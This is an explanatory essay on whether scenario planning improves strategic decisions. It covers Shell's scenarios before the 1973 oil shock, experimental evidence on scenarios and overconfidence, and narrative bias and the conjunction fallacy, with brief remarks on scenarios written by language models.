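# Does scenario planning improve strategic decisions, and can AI-generated scenarios do better?

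## What is scenario planning, and what is it meant to do?

In scenario planning, the people responsible for a decision prepare for an uncertain future by writing several contrasting accounts of how the world around them might change and asking what they would do in each. Military and government planners in the United States and France developed it in the 1950s. Large companies took it up from the late 1960s, mostly for decisions that take years to pay off and are hard to reverse, such as building a refinery or backing a technology. Its advocates say it makes people less sure of any single future and leads them to better choices.

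Writing scenarios used to take a team of specialists weeks or months. A language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write in response to instructions, can now write a dozen in minutes. Whether scenarios produced this quickly are worth having depends on what scenarios of any kind do for the people who use them.

### Scenarios, forecasts and their neighbours

A scenario is a description of a plausible course of events leading to a future state, with no claim that it will happen. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable it is, so anyone can later score it against the outcome. The forecast "Oil will cost 20 dollars in 1995" is wrong if the price that year is different, but a scenario in which oil costs 20 dollars is not, because it was only presented as plausible.

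Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* uses a working definition that Matthew Spaniol and Nicholas Rowland drew from the common elements of published definitions. Under this definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story, set in the future, about forces outside the organisation, and it belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. The last condition matters because readers tend to take a lone scenario, even a carefully hedged one, as a prediction. A scenario set, the group of contrasting scenarios used together in one exercise, makes that harder.

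The classic case against relying on forecasts comes from Pierre Wack, the French economist who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. They work while tomorrow resembles today but fail at turning points, when a wrong strategy does the most damage. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was 2.1% growth for the following year, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. Wack proposed separating what is already bound to happen, which he called predetermined elements, from what is open, which belongs in the scenarios, rather than trying to forecast better. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the rain.

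Two other techniques look similar. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one input to a model, say the oil price, holds the rest still and sees how far the answer moves. A scenario changes many things together and gives reasons why they would move together: a high oil price brings slower growth, which brings weaker demand for oil. In a war game, people play the opposing sides and respond to each other's moves, so the course of events emerges from play, whereas the writers of a scenario settle it beforehand. (The techniques combine well enough. A scenario often supplies the opening situation of a war game.)

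### The workshop method

Most exercises follow some version of a procedure called "intuitive logics", which *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard scenario method. An early trial that Wack ran at Shell's French subsidiary around 1970 shows how its central step works. The example that follows uses Wack's drivers but an invented decision about whether to build a new refinery in France.

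The group begins by naming the decision and how far ahead it needs to look. A refinery takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, so its scenarios must cover at least fifteen years. Next the group lists the drivers, the uncertain factors that could make one future differ from another, such as fuel demand, taxes, rival fuels and government policy. It leaves out anything predetermined, since that will be the same in every scenario, and ranks the drivers by how uncertain they are and how much they matter to the decision.

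Planners then pick the top two drivers and combine their possible values, which gives four futures if each driver has two values. Wack's team chose the supply of natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, and the French oil regime, which favoured national companies and held down Shell's share of the market. France might keep that regime or have to open it up to conform with European Community policy.

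| | France keeps its oil regime | France opens its oil market |
|---|---|---|
| **Little natural gas** | Oil has no strong rival, but Shell's share stays small | Oil has no strong rival and Shell can win customers |
| **Plentiful natural gas** | Gas takes customers from oil and Shell's share stays small | Gas takes customers from oil, and Shell competes for the rest |

Planners use only two drivers because three would give eight futures and four would give sixteen, too many for a management team to keep in mind.

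The group now writes a narrative for each box, explaining how the world got there from the present. It then asks how each option under consideration (build the refinery, build a smaller one, wait) would fare in each future. Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, says people stop working out what will happen and instead ask "What do we do if...?", and then what the answer means for what they do now. The group is looking for a robust option, one that does acceptably in all or most of the scenarios, which here might be the smaller refinery. Last, the participants choose early signs that would show which future is arriving, such as a court ruling against the French regime or a large gas discovery.

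Real exercises are less orderly. The journalist Art Kleiner, quoted in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), describes planners playing out the implications of their stories and then using them to start over.

Wack, the field's most famous practitioner, was disappointed with the four scenarios that came from crossing two obvious uncertainties. He wrote that they gave the company "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies and little help in choosing among them. He valued the exercise as a search tool, because studying how the uncertainties interacted taught his team which outcomes were really open. But he regarded it as a beginner's stage, whereas it is now the central step in scenario workshops.

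Almost every stage of the workshop produces text, such as a list, a grid, a story or a set of warning signs, so language models fit into it easily. There are several ways to use them and other programs. Research on these uses has lagged behind practice. Chermack and colleagues, who edited a 2026 special issue on scenario planning, mention several submissions on AI that did not get through review and call the subject under-explored.

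### Quality, and the refusal of probabilities

Practitioners usually want five things from a set of scenarios. Each scenario should be plausible, meaning that a knowledgeable reader can see how it might come about. It should be internally consistent, so a scenario in which industry booms while energy use collapses needs an explanation. It should also be relevant to the decision and challenge what the decision makers already believe. Finally, the scenarios should differ enough that an option that succeeds in one could fail in another.

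These criteria can conflict. Managers find what they already expect most plausible, so a scenario that challenges them seems less plausible. Wack therefore included one "surprise-free" scenario that matched the managers' own outlook, because people tend to reject a whole set of scenarios if none of it reflects their thinking. The field also lacks standard, objective measures of scenario quality, as Chermack and colleagues acknowledge. They discuss a review of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies that used a longer list of criteria, including transparency, creativity and comparability. A set can also meet the usual criteria and still be useless. Wack thought his first full set for Shell's top management, in 1971, covered a wide range and was internally consistent, but the directors could not use it.

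The Oxford approach to scenario planning, as Ivey Publishing describes it, deliberately relies on plausibility rather than probability, and avoids both percentages and labels such as "best case" and "worst case". One reason is that a political upheaval or a new technology may have no track record from which to calculate a probability. Another is that managers may plan for a scenario labelled "60%" and forget the others. Shell's planners did use probabilities in January 1971, when they forecast what oil-producing governments would charge. As Jefferson (2022) recalls in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, they apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Events had proved that figure far too low just before Michael Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974.

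But a company deciding how much to spend on protection against an oil embargo needs some idea of the odds. If the planners refuse to give any, each manager will make a private guess that nobody examines. Shell's planners did not strictly avoid probabilities themselves. Wack described one family of his 1972 scenarios as the most likely outcome, and he used probability to argue against a rival scenario. That scenario required finding enough oil in every producing region, and Shell's exploration staff put the chance at about 30% for each region individually. If the regions were independent, the probability of success in even three of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.

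Leaving out probabilities also makes scenarios hard to evaluate. A scenario without a probability cannot turn out wrong, so it is hard to give it credit when something like it happens. This problem affects the most famous story in the field.

### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, wrote imagined sequences of events in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. In 1961 he left to form the Hudson Institute, which sold RAND's methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022). In France, meanwhile, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded a school called *la prospective*, which starts from the future people want and uses it to guide policy. Crawford lists a third tradition alongside these, in which analysts extend statistical trends, adjust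 them for events that might change them, and attach probabilities. Scenario work can therefore include probabilities, and refusing to assign them is a habit of just one school, the one that grew up around Shell.

Methods have multiplied since. In *Directions in Scenario Planning Literature*, Amorim Varum and Melo surveyed 101 academic articles published up to 2006, around 70% of which had appeared after 2000. They repeat earlier reviewers' complaint about "methodological chaos", and the worry of one of those reviewers, Steven Schnaars, that researchers had never adequately tested most of the models. Without such tests, the field relied on Shell's example.

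### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and imposed an embargo, and oil prices quadrupled. In its own history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Enough of Shell's internal documents survive to check what its decision makers had imagined before the crisis.

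Since 1965 Shell had planned with a six-year forecasting system that assumed past trends would continue. Experimental studies of the years to 2000 then suggested that oil would turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market, and in 1971 Shell began to try scenarios alongside the forecasts. In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios to top management, in two families. In the A family, producing countries held back supply and prices rose substantially by the end of 1975, when an agreement on oil prices was due for renegotiation. In one A scenario private enterprise coped, in another governments intervened, and in the third nobody found a solution. In the B family there was enough oil, and the planners wrote these scenarios largely to discredit them. One required ten years of weak economic growth. Another, the "three miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries everywhere, producers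 willing to exhaust their reserves, and no war or accident, since there would be no spare capacity.

The prices in the scenarios were less extreme than the narratives. Jefferson reports that the highest price in the scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario named "Energy Crisis". Before joining the company, he had given a Shell chairman his own best guess of $10 to $12, and he writes that the actual rise was in line with what the two of them expected. In May 1973 the planners issued a paper built on a single scenario that threatened the "well-being and progress of the industrialised world", though they accepted that it rested on an extreme assumption. The planners were right about the mechanism and direction of the price change, but they expected it about two years too late and their highest price was too low.

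Wack remembered a bolder set of scenarios in 1973, which treated the shock as certain and compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. "The Rapids" is now the best-known phrase in scenario planning. Jefferson writes that it was introduced in a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Andersson writes in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that the planners started work on the Rapids scenarios in 1971. Later accounts may have made some of the sequence neater than it was.

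Shell used the scenarios to warn the governments of oil-importing countries, and asked its larger operating companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios. Planners told the refining and shipping businesses to expect low growth. Shell was already decentralised, and it gave its national companies still more freedom to respond in their own way. Yet Wack estimated that no more than a third of the critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentation, which he called a shock. The embargo itself persuaded the remaining doubters, which makes the method's success less impressive.

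Scenarios also helped to justify some bad investments. Shell expected higher oil prices to favour nuclear power, so in 1973 it bought half of a reactor business, Gulf General Atomics. It had left the business by 1981, after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably. Jefferson adds that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland paid too little attention to the risk of upheaval in Iran later in the decade and prepared too late for the price collapse that followed. In his experience, the scenarios mostly had a more modest benefit, which was to dampen enthusiasm for new refineries and chemical plants that the market would not have supported. That seems the more believable benefit.

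Even if Shell had anticipated the 1973 oil shock perfectly, that would not show that scenario planning was the reason, because people without Shell's scenarios also saw trouble coming. In *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (Bösch and Graf, eds., 2014), Nuno Luis Madureira names three men who came close to anticipating the shock: Wack, Newland, and James Akins, an American official. Andersson mentions a BP study that foresaw a supply constraint, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies gave governments similar warnings. Official forecasts were poor, however, with planners at the time expecting oil to cost $3 to $4.50 in 1985, when the actual price was about $10 (all in 1971 prices).

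Shell's key finding about a sellers' market came from studies done before the company adopted scenarios. Good oil analysts might have reached the same view and pressed it just as hard in an ordinary memorandum. This can't be tested, because there is no comparison case with the same analysts and no scenarios. Also, a set of six scenarios, three with a supply crisis and three without, will match whatever happens, at least in outline.

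Fosbrook traces the legend of Wack the visionary to Shell insiders, business journalists and ghostwriters of the late 1980s and 1990s, some of whom sold scenario planning for a living. Firms whose scenarios missed had no reason to commission books about them, which may help explain why Shell's story is the one that spread. Historians still disagree about how much the scenarios changed Shell's operations. Turnbull welcomes Fosbrook's scepticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the work did influence the company. Turnbull could well be right, but that wouldn't show that the influence improved Shell's decisions.

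### Four separate claims

Two former Shell planners, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. If so, it should not be judged by how often its scenarios come true, and its defenders need to say how it should be judged. Those defenders make at least four different claims for it, often together.

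The most measurable benefit claimed for scenarios is that they reduce overconfidence, which means being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a manager gives a hundred ranges for future prices and sales and is 90% sure that each contains the actual figure. About ninety of them should. If only fifty do, her ranges are too narrow and she is overconfident. Overconfidence is a form of poor calibration, where calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Testing calibration takes many judgments, because even a well-calibrated person will be wrong about one in ten of the things she is 90% sure of. Scenarios without probabilities have no calibration to measure, so the test applies to the people who use them.

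Scenarios are also supposed to help people notice threats and opportunities they would otherwise miss. A researcher can test that by counting what participants bring up before and after an exercise, or by asking outside experts to judge whether the additions matter. The claim about choices is that managers who have worked through several futures will prefer plans they can adjust, such as building in stages. Testing this requires evidence about the decisions managers make. Flexible plans aren't necessarily better, though, because flexibility costs money and the firm that commits early sometimes wins. The last claim, about organisational learning, is that a company comes to share a better picture of its surroundings and acts on it over years. Only field studies of firms can test this, and in those it is hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from everything else that happened in the meantime.

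Chermack and colleagues list benefits of all these kinds and refer to scenario planning's "proven advantages", though the same article calls for better ways to measure its effects on thinking. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. In 1972, Shell's managers listened to the scenarios at length and appreciated them, but most then went on as before. Similarly, a person can widen her price ranges after an exercise and still build the same refinery, or widen them so much that they are useless to her.

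## Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

When people give a range that they are 90% sure will contain a future figure, such as a stock price, the figure falls inside it only about 50 to 60% of the time. *Unpacking the Future*, a paper on getting people to widen such ranges, reports this as the usual result. If the errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are centred correctly, the ranges would need to be about twice as wide to contain the figure 90% of the time.

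Overconfidence can be expensive. Russo and Schoemaker's *Managing Overconfidence*, a 1992 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an American manufacturer whose marketing staff were confident it would sell between 23 and 35 units a day. The company designed a highly automated factory for that range. Then a recession pushed sales well below 23, and the factory ran far below its break-even point and lost enormous sums.

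Planners expect scenarios to reduce overconfidence because a manager who has just worked through a scenario about a recession should find it harder to leave one out of her range of forecasts. Some researchers test this by asking people for a range and checking whether scenarios make it wider. Others ask people how sure they are of a forecast or a recommendation. People who become surer don't always give a narrower range.

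### Wider ranges, and narrower ones

The best-known evidence in favour of scenarios comes from Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). In two of its four experiments, MBA students chose a strategic issue from work or home and named quantities that mattered to it, such as a profit margin or a market share. They gave a best guess and a 90% range for each quantity, then estimated again after working with scenarios. Their ranges were wider the second time. No control group answered twice without scenarios, so some of the widening may have come from thinking about the question again, or from guessing what the experimenter hoped to see.

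The same article contains an opposite result, which later summaries often leave out. In *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, a doctoral thesis that reviews these experiments, Crawford (2021) describes students who wrote one-page scripts explaining how extreme events might happen. Those who wrote both a high and a low scenario ended up with narrower ranges. In a note to *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995), Schoemaker attributes this to the students not believing their own reasons. A student who tries to explain how a firm's profits could triple may find the story so strained that she stops taking the possibility seriously. According to the same note, thinking of reasons usually improves people's calibration.

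Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group. They asked 186 psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago and the population of the world over the next fifty years. Before forecasting, some read one short scenario about how the quantity might change, some read two, and the control group read none. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, although the second scenario was supposed to reduce overconfidence.

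The scenarios also changed the ranges, and in Crawford's account they changed them in the reverse of Schoemaker's pattern.

| What participants did | Their ranges | Their stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote or read one scenario (Schoemaker) | Wider | Not measured |
| Wrote a high and a low scenario (Schoemaker) | Narrower | Not measured |
| Read one scenario (Kuhn and Sniezek) | Narrower | Higher |
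| Read a high and a low scenario (Kuhn and Sniezek) | Wider | Higher |

In the last row, the same people became surer of their forecasts and also allowed for a wider spread of outcomes. These results are compatible, because someone who has read two accounts of what might drive the murder rate up or down can feel better informed and trust her own estimate more, while also realizing that the rate could end up far from it. Whether she is now more or less overconfident depends on which of the two answers is used, and Kuhn and Sniezek could not check either against the actual outcomes because the fifty years had not passed.

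In an older experiment, Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave students and corporate planners past figures, asked them to forecast sales, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Participants who also received an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle-ground scenario were more confident but no more accurate. Crawford adds that when they learned the size of their errors, they were just as surprised as those who hadn't seen scenarios. Market instability affected participants' surprise much more than scenarios did. Advocates of scenarios promise above all that users will be less surprised, so the finding about surprise may be worse for them than the rise in confidence.

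### An experiment with a known answer

Researchers can tell that a range is too narrow only if they know how much the quantity really varies. *When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental to Judgmental Demand Forecasts* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) therefore used invented data, with twenty weeks of sales for each of six imaginary phones and tablets. Each product's sales varied randomly around a true average of 125 units a week, with no trend. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the other three.

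The participants were 68 business students on a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. For each product, they forecast sales in week 21 and gave the probability that actual sales would fall within 5% of their forecast. They also decided how many units to make, within a total capacity of 750. The researchers randomly assigned 23 students to see only the sales charts. Another 23 also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the remaining 22 read strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and a fair price, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

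Students without scenarios missed the true average of 125 units by an average of 16.9. Students given mild scenarios missed by 24.3, and those given strong ones missed by 23.4. A commercial forecasting program that used only the sales figures missed by 10.7. The difference between students with and without scenarios was much too large to attribute to chance, but the strength of the wording made no reliable difference.

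The students' stated probabilities show how much variation they expected. Suppose a student forecasts sales of 140 units and is 80% sure of being within 5%, or 7 units. In a bell curve, 80% of outcomes fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so her answer implies a standard deviation of 7 ÷ 1.28, or about 5.5 units. The true figure was 12.5 for the steadier products and 25 for the more variable ones. Even if 140 had been the right centre, her chance of being within 7 units would have been about 42% for the steadier products and 22% for the more variable ones.

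Nearly every student made this mistake. Of the 408 standard deviations the researchers worked out this way, only six were too high. The scenarios made no significant difference. In all three groups, the students' answers implied a standard deviation of around 5 or 6 units, and it was almost the same for steady products as for variable ones. The students seem to have paid little attention to how much each product varied.

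People who extend a chart by eye give too much weight to the latest point, and the scenarios made this error worse. In the researchers' statistical model, if a product with steady sales had sold 10 units more than average in week 20, students without scenarios forecast about 8 units too many for week 21, while students with scenarios forecast about 16 too many. Goodwin and colleagues think that students who saw a random rise in sales took the optimistic scenario as the explanation and ignored the pessimistic one, and did the reverse when sales had fallen. They did not observe what the students were thinking, but this explanation fits the numbers well.

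Students who saw scenarios also made worse production plans. By the researchers' calculation, the plans of students without scenarios would sell 665 units on average, against 628 with mild scenarios and 643 with strong ones. Making 125 of each item would have sold about 696. The researchers then recalculated the plans by replacing each student's forecast with the program's, keeping the gap between the student's forecast and order, and spreading any unused or excess capacity evenly so that every plan came to 750 units. With these changes, the groups no longer differed significantly. Most students in every group had left some capacity unused, with no significant difference between the groups, so the original difference in sales probably came from the forecasts. Students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts, which suggests that evaluations may be unreliable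 when they rely on asking participants whether an exercise helped.

The design puts scenarios at a disadvantage in one respect. True average sales stayed at 125 whatever the scenarios described, so the scenarios contained nothing that would help predict sales. In a real company, a supplier dispute is relevant information, and a forecaster who reacts to it may be right. But this objection applies only to the accuracy of the forecasts. The scenarios could still have made students less confident, and giving both scenarios equal weight would not have made their forecasts worse.

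The experiment also differs greatly from Wack's work at Shell. Predicting next week's sales of a steady product from twenty weeks of data doesn't require scenarios. The experiment is better evidence about giving people best-case and worst-case stories alongside a forecast, as companies routinely do, than about a workshop on whether to build a refinery.

### How one scenario changes the reading of another

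The expected benefit of a set of scenarios depends on readers considering each one separately. Reading about a boom, for example, shouldn't change a planner's forecast of what the company would sell in a recession. *Contrast Effects in Judgmental Forecasting* (2019) tested in two experiments whether people reason this way. Participants forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a given best-case or worst-case scenario had come true. Some saw only that scenario, and others also saw the opposite one.

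Also reading the opposite scenario made people's forecasts more extreme, higher if they were assuming the best case and lower if they were assuming the worst. People who read both scenarios were also more confident in their forecasts than people who read only one.

This may explain why a pair of scenarios widened the ranges in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment. If people take the top of their range from the good scenario and the bottom from the bad one, contrast will push the two ends apart. The range would be wider, and perhaps closer to the right width, even though the reader has learned nothing about how variable the quantity is. No one has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, how much the range widens should depend on how sharply the scenarios differ. Whoever writes the scenarios decides that, so there is no reason to expect the range to end up the right width.

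### Transport experts and thirty-year investments

The experiments above used short tasks, mostly with students. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues came much closer to real scenario planning in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next thirty years. The participants included freight company owners, transport executives and government planners. The agencies chose them for their knowledge of the region and told them their views would feed into its plans.

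A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then sent each expert one of three or four scenarios, assigned at random within each type of organisation. On the morning of the workshop, experts with the same scenario met as a group, watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, compared the groups' votes and discussed which investments were robust. They then answered the questionnaire a third time.

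The first two workshops measured confidence. At a state transport department, experts judged 16 investments before and after the full exercise, giving 343 pairs of judgments. They changed 55% of these judgments in some way, but the overall spread of answers, from "highly certain" to "highly uncertain", did not change significantly. At an ocean port, experts judged 15 investments on a finer scale, from 50–50 to 100% certain. Their judgments changed in about 70% of the 285 pairs. Mean confidence was 0.811 before the exercise and 0.814 after.

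Average confidence did not change, but confidence rose in some judgments and fell in others. At the port, the number of judgments in the "almost totally certain" band fell from 63 to 52, and the number in the "fairly likely" band fell from 46 to 31, while the "very likely" band between them grew from 45 to 71. The number of completely certain judgments stayed at 51. At the transport department, 94 of the 343 judgments were against the investment after the exercise, compared with 69 before. The participants had apparently reconsidered the investments without becoming less sure of their views in general.

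The experts' judgments tended to follow the scenario they had worked with. After the morning session at the port, they had changed 62 judgments about investments that their group had voted useful in its scenario, and 39 of these changes (63%) favoured the investment, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments voted wasteful, 48 of 70 changes (69%) went against the investment, compared with 53% of all changes. Advocates of scenario planning would hope for this result, but the experts who rated the investments were the same people who had voted on them.

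Experts were least likely to change the judgments they were most certain about. At the transport department, they changed 36% of the judgments they had initially called highly certain and about 70% of the others. The figures at the port were almost the same. This is a problem because overconfidence does the most harm in the judgments people are surest of. But Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that part of this pattern comes from the scale. An expert who is already certain that the agency should build a rail line can't record that the scenario strengthened her view.

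In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts answered questions about flexibility instead. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports, they chose among four ways of investing. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that type of infrastructure and settle the details later. The experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time afterwards. The second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%, and the most flexible rose from 7% to 11%.

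None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's opinion after the full exercise. More than half of all judgments changed, but a one-step shift in confidence counted as a change, and people who answer the same thirty questions a week apart will shift some answers anyway. The move towards flexibility is harder to explain as noise. Still, the experts had just spent an afternoon discussing which investments would hold up in every future, and the questionnaire described how flexible each option was, so they could easily see which answer fitted the exercise. The results are also less certain than the statistics suggest. The researchers compared the before and after percentages as if they came from two separate groups, but the same 27 people each answered 13 times on both occasions.

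The finding on confidence has a different limit, which is that nobody can tell whether 0.81 was too high. "The agency should expand this port" is a recommendation, so no outcome could show whether an expert who was 81% sure of it was well calibrated. The workshops show that a realistic exercise didn't change experts' confidence, but they don't show that the experts were overconfident to begin with. Overconfidence is still a fair guess, given the results from Goodwin's students and the general record on ranges.

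### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both stated confidence and the width of ranges in the same people and found that the two could rise together, so a finding about one cannot refute a finding about the other. Schoemaker measured ranges, while Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in a yes-or-no recommendation, so their result does not contradict Schoemaker's, although they present it as contradicting both earlier experiments. It does conflict with Kuhn and Sniezek's finding that students became more confident, because the experts in the Phadnis study showed no change in confidence.

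The wording of the question also matters. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few recent controlled experiments. The researchers recruited 264 people with degrees through an online platform and showed them diagrams of the causes behind British house prices and English deaths from COVID-19. The participants saw the current figure and then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked some for "probable" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "surprising" ones.

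When people were asked for probable high and low house prices, the average gap between the two was £66,000 to £85,000, depending on how complicated a diagram they had seen. The gap was £83,000 to £100,000 for plausible values and £174,000 to £213,000 for surprising ones. For COVID-19 deaths, surprising values again had the widest gap, while the gaps for probable and plausible values did not differ significantly. The diagram's complexity had no significant effect for either house prices or deaths.

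This counts against the practice, common in the school that grew up around Shell, of asking for plausible futures to get people past probable ones, since most participants seem to have heard almost the same question. But the experiment doesn't show that the word "surprising" cures overconfidence. People who are asked for surprising values will name more extreme ones even if their beliefs haven't changed. The researchers also measured how far apart the two values were, not how often the later figure fell between them. The word still looks useful as a prompt for workshops that keep producing cautious scenarios, and it is easy to try.

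The number of scenarios has an effect, but its direction is unsettled. Kuhn and Sniezek found that one scenario or two raised confidence equally, while the contrast experiments found more confidence with two. The questions differed, though, because participants in the contrast experiments were asked to forecast as if the scenario had come true. Reading a high and a low scenario widened the ranges people gave, while writing the two scenarios themselves narrowed their ranges.

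That last difference suggests that reading and writing scenarios have different effects, perhaps because a reader can accept a short story about rising crime without looking at it closely, whereas a writer has to supply every step and notices the weak ones. This explanation is conjecture, because the two studies differed in many other ways, any of which could have reversed the result. Schoemaker's students had up to a week, wrote a page about something they knew well, and looked one to five years ahead. Kuhn and Sniezek's had less than 45 minutes, read a paragraph about a public issue, and looked up to fifty years ahead. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the missing control group in Schoemaker's study or his students' familiarity with their topics could also explain the difference. Schoemaker's own comparison doesn't support a simple rule either. When his students worked with a single scenario,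 ranges widened for both those who read it and those who wrote it, and the readers had the wider ranges.

Researchers have not separated the effect of expertise from that of setting. Crawford notes that all the studies in her review that found no change had used experts, who also tended to do the exercises in their own organisations and spend much longer on them. Experts' judgments may be harder to change, or may already have been at the limit of the scale. Alternatively, a day of argument with colleagues may cancel the rise in confidence that comes from just reading a story. Schnaars and Topol tested both planners and students and found no difference in accuracy, but their short sales-forecasting task is weak evidence on whether the two groups would respond alike to a long strategy exercise.

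No one has run the experiment that would settle most of this. Researchers would ask some managers facing a real decision to build scenarios, and others to spend the same time discussing the decision without them. Everyone would then give ranges, and the researchers would later check how many contained the actual result. A third group could use the simpler procedure in *Unpacking the Future*, which gets people to widen their ranges without any stories. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, did check experts' forecasts against events, but his scenario experiments mainly looked at the probabilities people give to particular outcomes rather than ranges.

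The evidence that scenarios reduce overconfidence is weak. Schoemaker found that people's ranges widened, but he had no control group, and most of the controlled experiments on confidence in forecasts found that it rose. In the one case where the researchers knew the true spread, scenarios didn't help. A planner who wants to know whether a workshop has made her colleagues more realistic would learn more by collecting their ranges for a few quantities before and after it than by asking how confident they feel. The quantities should be ones that will be known within a year or two, so that she can keep the ranges and compare them with the outcomes.

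In all the experiments on confidence that Crawford reviewed, participants read scenarios somebody else had written. A manager who asks a language model for scenarios and reads them is in much the same position, and she may well become more confident in the forecast she already had.

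## Can a detailed story make an unlikely future seem likely?

Scenarios affect people's confidence in their own forecasts, and they can also make the events they describe seem more likely. Narrative bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because it comes in a vivid, coherent story.

Suppose a shipping company's planners write a scenario about a country where the company uses the main port. A drought ruins the harvest, bread prices double, riots break out in the capital, the government falls, the army takes power, and the generals close the port. Suppose also that the drought is 80% likely and that each later step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so it is unlikely even though every step in it seems likely.

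Yet the extra steps make the scenario read better, because readers can't easily see why generals would close a port until they know about the riots and the coup. So a writer who adds causes to make a scenario more convincing also makes it less likely that all of it will happen. The company only cares whether the port closes, and a strike or a war could close it too, so a closure is more probable than this particular story. Many readers confuse the two probabilities.

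### The conjunction fallacy

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. This is the conjunction rule, and people commit the conjunction fallacy when they directly compare the combination with one of its parts and judge the combination more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken single woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second description can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

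The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda. She sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the fit. When the researchers left out the sketch and said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Training in statistics helped, though 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses still made the mistake. Medical expertise didn't seem to help. Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. In one case, the patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five problems like this, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

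Scenarios rely more on causes than on personality sketches, but causes have a similar effect. In another experiment, students considered a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% said he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. In a second version of the question, one man had the heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55. Age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the share who wrongly rated the combination as more likely fell to 29%.

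Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked Canadian students how probable various events were in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many of them had used scenarios at work. For each question, some people saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

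| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

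(The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the influence of a few very high answers.)

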